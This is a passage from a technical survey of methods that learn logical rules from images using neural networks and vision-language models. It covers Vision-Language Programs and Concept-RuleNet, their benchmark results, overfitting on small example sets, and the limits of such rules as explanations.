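One of Cunnington and colleagues' tasks is to learn the rules of a card game from pictures of the cards. Suppose the network misreads a card, so that one game seems to break the true rule. The true program has length 6, and a program with an extra exception for this game has length 12. If the network was unsure and the penalty is 2, the true program's length plus penalty is 8, so the learner chooses it. If the network was confident and the penalty is 10, the true program's total is 16, so the learner adds an exception that doesn't exist in the game. Because confident mistakes do the most damage, the researchers also tried a network designed to be less confident about unfamiliar pictures.

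The learned rules were tested on cards from other decks, rotated digits and photographs with altered colours. They beat neural networks and decision-tree models trained on the same number of examples until these altered pictures made up about 80% of the test set.

The experiments include photographs of indoor scenes, but there the network predicts the type of scene, and the rules only assign that type to a broader group. For example, a rule might assign bathrooms to "home". Such a rule can be correct without explaining why a photograph was classified as a bathroom, because the network makes that decision by itself.

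### Vision-Language Programs

To learn rules about what a photograph shows, a system needs predicates for its contents. Vision-Language Programs (VLP), a method by Wust and colleagues, gets these predicates from a vision-language model, without training a detector for the task. It starts with a few positive and negative images and works in three stages.

First, the vision-language model generates a vocabulary from the images, typically ten objects, five to ten properties, and a few actions. For photographs of birthday parties, this might include "birthday cake", "candles", "colourful" and "blow". The model then processes the images one at a time and lists which of these terms apply. Its output for one image could be `[[birthday cake], [candles, colorful]]`, which means that the image contains a birthday cake and colourful candles.

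Next, the method builds a grammar, a set of rules for which programs are allowed. For example, a true-or-false expression can be `exists_object` applied to an object name, or two true-or-false expressions joined by `and`. Depending on the dataset, the grammar also allows `or`, `not`, exclusive "or", and counting. Each word e from the vocabulary gets a weight,

w(e) = (n_pos / N_pos) × n_pos / (n_pos + n_neg),

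where n_pos and n_neg are how often it occurs in positive and negative images, and N_pos is the number of positive images. Suppose there are six positives. If "birthday cake" occurs in all six and in one negative, its weight is 1 × 6/7 ≈ 0.86. If "candles" occurs in all six and in three negatives, its weight is 1 × 6/9 ≈ 0.67.

Finally, a search spends up to ten seconds trying programs, starting with those whose parts have high weights. It returns the program that classifies the most example images correctly and uses the weights to settle ties. In the birthday example, Wust and colleagues print this result:

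```
(and (exists_object (get_objects IMG) birthday cake)
     (exists_object (get_objects IMG) candles))
```

The program is equivalent to a clause that requires a birthday cake and candles. When the researchers prompted a vision-language model directly for the rule, its output was that the positive images contain candles, which is also true of one negative image.

The researchers tested five open models from 2025, with 7 to 30 billion parameters. They asked each model to state a rule and then apply it to new images. The table gives averages over the five models. Accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative images, so guessing gives 50%.

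| Dataset | Typical rule | Example images | Asked directly (%) | VLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-HOI | someone is carrying a surfboard | 12 | 64.3 | 72.9 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | a lighthouse by the sea | 12 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| Bongard-RWR | round objects | 12 | 50.1 | 53.3 |
| COCOLogic | a dog or a car, but not both | 20 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | small metal cube and small metal sphere | 20 | 48.5 | 75.2 |

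VLP scored 8.4 points higher than direct questioning on average, but most of that gain comes from CLEVR-Hans3, the only dataset of simple shapes. On the four photographic datasets, the gain is 3.9 points, and VLP did worse in 5 of the 20 comparisons. Wust and colleagues attribute the small gain on Bongard-OpenWorld partly to wrong labels, because a program that fits a wrong label exactly will fail on new images.

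The gains seem to come from the search. When the researchers gave the models the same written lists of objects and properties and asked them to find the rule themselves, the models did no better on average than when they worked from the images.

They also compared VLP with GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, running each version once. GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 78.5% on COCOLogic and 65.0% on CLEVR-Hans3. A version that used VLP without extended reasoning scored 81.8% and 68.3%, and used less than a sixth as much text on COCOLogic. The CLEVR-Hans3 test has 60 images, so the difference there is only two images. These results don't show whether the stronger models of late 2026 would still gain from a separate search.

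### How twelve photographs can mislead the search

A search over many programs can easily find one that fits a handful of images by chance. Ten objects, ten properties and the 100 ways to combine them give 120 simple conditions. Joining two of these with "and" or "or" gives about 14,000 programs. If each program answered at random on 12 images, three or four would be expected to get all 12 right. Real programs don't answer at random, but this estimate still suggests that 12 images provide little evidence.

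For the surfboard task, the program one model produced from 12 or 20 examples was "someone is holding something". This worked because the negative photographs showed people surfing or standing near a surfboard, and none showed someone holding a different object, such as an umbrella. With 100 examples, the program required a person to be holding a surfboard or standing with one. Accuracy generally rose with VLP as the researchers added images, but it did not improve with direct questioning.

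On CLEVR-Hans3, one program classified a scene as positive if exactly one of two statements was true: "there is a red object" and "there is no gold metallic cylinder". The program was right for 19 of the 20 examples, but a reader can see that this is probably a coincidence. When the researchers removed "red" and "gold" from the vocabulary, accuracy rose by 13.3 points. They also noticed that an InternVL3 model often failed to report the size of objects, so they added a function that queries size directly, and accuracy reached 96%. VLP made both problems visible, but a person still had to correct the vocabulary.

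These CLEVR-Hans3 results provide no evidence that VLP can avoid relying on the confounders the dataset is known for. According to the Wust supplement, the test images came from the validation set, where the confounders are still correlated with the classes.

### Rules written by a language model

In VLP, a search chooses the rule by its accuracy on labelled images. In *Concept-RuleNet* (AAAI 2026), Sinha, Xiong and colleagues use a language model to choose the rules instead. A vision-language model first lists things it detects in training images of each class. GPT-4o-mini then proposes symbols based on these lists, combines up to three of them into a rule, and estimates how strongly they imply the class. The system keeps rules that score above 0.7. This score is the language model's estimate of a rule's plausibility, not a measure of its accuracy on images. Langenfeld and colleagues also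 use a model that writes its own rules, but they check the resulting programs against the training drawings before using them.

The symbols are more sensible when they are based on images. An earlier method that didn't use images proposed "high demand for housing" as a sign of a dense residential area in satellite photographs, and "presence of an allergic stimulus" as a sign of a basophil, a type of white blood cell. Nobody could check either sign by looking at the picture. With images, the rules for basophils include "presence of basophilic granules". The granules are visible, but the phrase nearly repeats the name of the class, and a model may have to recognise a basophil to decide whether the granules are basophilic.

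To classify a new image, a vision-language model gives each symbol a probability. The score of a rule is the lowest probability among its symbols, and the score of a class is that of its best rule. The system then mixes this with the model's direct answer:

final score = (1 − λ) × direct answer + λ × rule score.

In the published example, the direct answer gives "basophil" a score of 0.48 and the best rule gives it 0.95. With λ = 0.5, the final score is their average, about 0.72. The printed rule therefore explains only part of the score, and it can even favour a different class from the one the system chooses. Suppose the rules give class A 0.6 and class B 0.5, while the direct answer gives A 0.3 and B 0.6. The final scores are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, so the system answers B although the rules favour A.

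On satellite photographs, the vision-language model InstructBLIP was 41.3% accurate alone and 57.3% accurate with λ = 0.7. Accuracy fell back to 48.0% at λ = 0.9, so the rules were not enough by themselves. On blood cells, the system raised accuracy from 10–12% to 15–19%, depending on the model, while guessing among the eight cell types would give 12.5%. Sinha and colleagues used older models. With accuracy this low, the blood-cell rules are of little use as explanations, even if they sound sensible.

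### What do these programs explain?

A VLP program is a built-in rule, meaning that it computes the answer from the reported objects. People can run it, edit it and trace a mistake to a particular image. But each predicate depends on a model with billions of parameters, which is much harder to inspect than αILP's detector.

The words can also mean something different from what they appear to mean. The instructions for reporting objects include an example in which a table and a cup are visible, but neither has a property from the vocabulary, so the correct report is an empty list. A model that follows this example may leave out a table with none of these properties, and the condition "no table" would then hold for a photograph that shows a table. The model also receives the whole vocabulary at once, so whether it reports "candles" could depend on which other words are in the list. If so, the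 same predicate would have slightly different meanings in different tasks.

The researchers checked how often the models' reports had a usable format and whether the vocabularies contained the words needed for the true rule. Neither check tests whether a report is accurate for a particular photograph. For example, a model could report candles because the photograph contains a cake, even if there are no candles.

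The program also does not describe how the vision-language model would have answered without it. In the task about round objects, the program from one of the Qwen models correctly required something round. When the researchers asked the same model directly, it proposed a rule about abundance and classified both test images as positive. As an explanation of that direct answer, the program would be wrong about both the reason and the result.

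VLP also can't express some of the rules that made logic attractive. Its programs have no variables for individual objects, so they can require a green block and a blue block but can't require the green one to be on top. Wust and colleagues list spatial relations as a limitation of the method.

### Many classes, long rules and vague categories

There is little evidence on larger problems. In V-LoL and VLP, the task is only to decide whether an image belongs to one class, and the largest set of classes in the VLP experiments has ten. One could learn a separate program for each of 1,000 classes, but the programs would have to be very precise. If each wrongly accepted 5% of the images from other classes, about 50 programs for the wrong classes would accept a typical image, and another method would be needed to choose among them. The fidelity of rules extracted from CNNs already fell below 50%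 with ten kinds of room.

Long rules are difficult for other reasons. VLP limits the depth of its programs, and Concept-RuleNet limits rules to three symbols because longer ones brought little benefit. Every method, including those given the true facts, did worse on V-LoL's complex rule than on its simpler ones. Longer rules also need more examples, because the number of programs that fit the examples by chance grows quickly with length.

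Some categories may have no short definition in terms of visible parts. The photographic puzzles include "living room" and "aerial view", which Wust and colleagues describe as vague and not always tied to particular objects. A rule for "living room" could list sofas, televisions and rugs, with exceptions for hotel lobbies and furniture shops, and still miss many living rooms. If a vision-language model supplies the predicates, "living room" can itself become one. A rule with that single condition may be very accurate, but the vision-language model is then doing all the classification.
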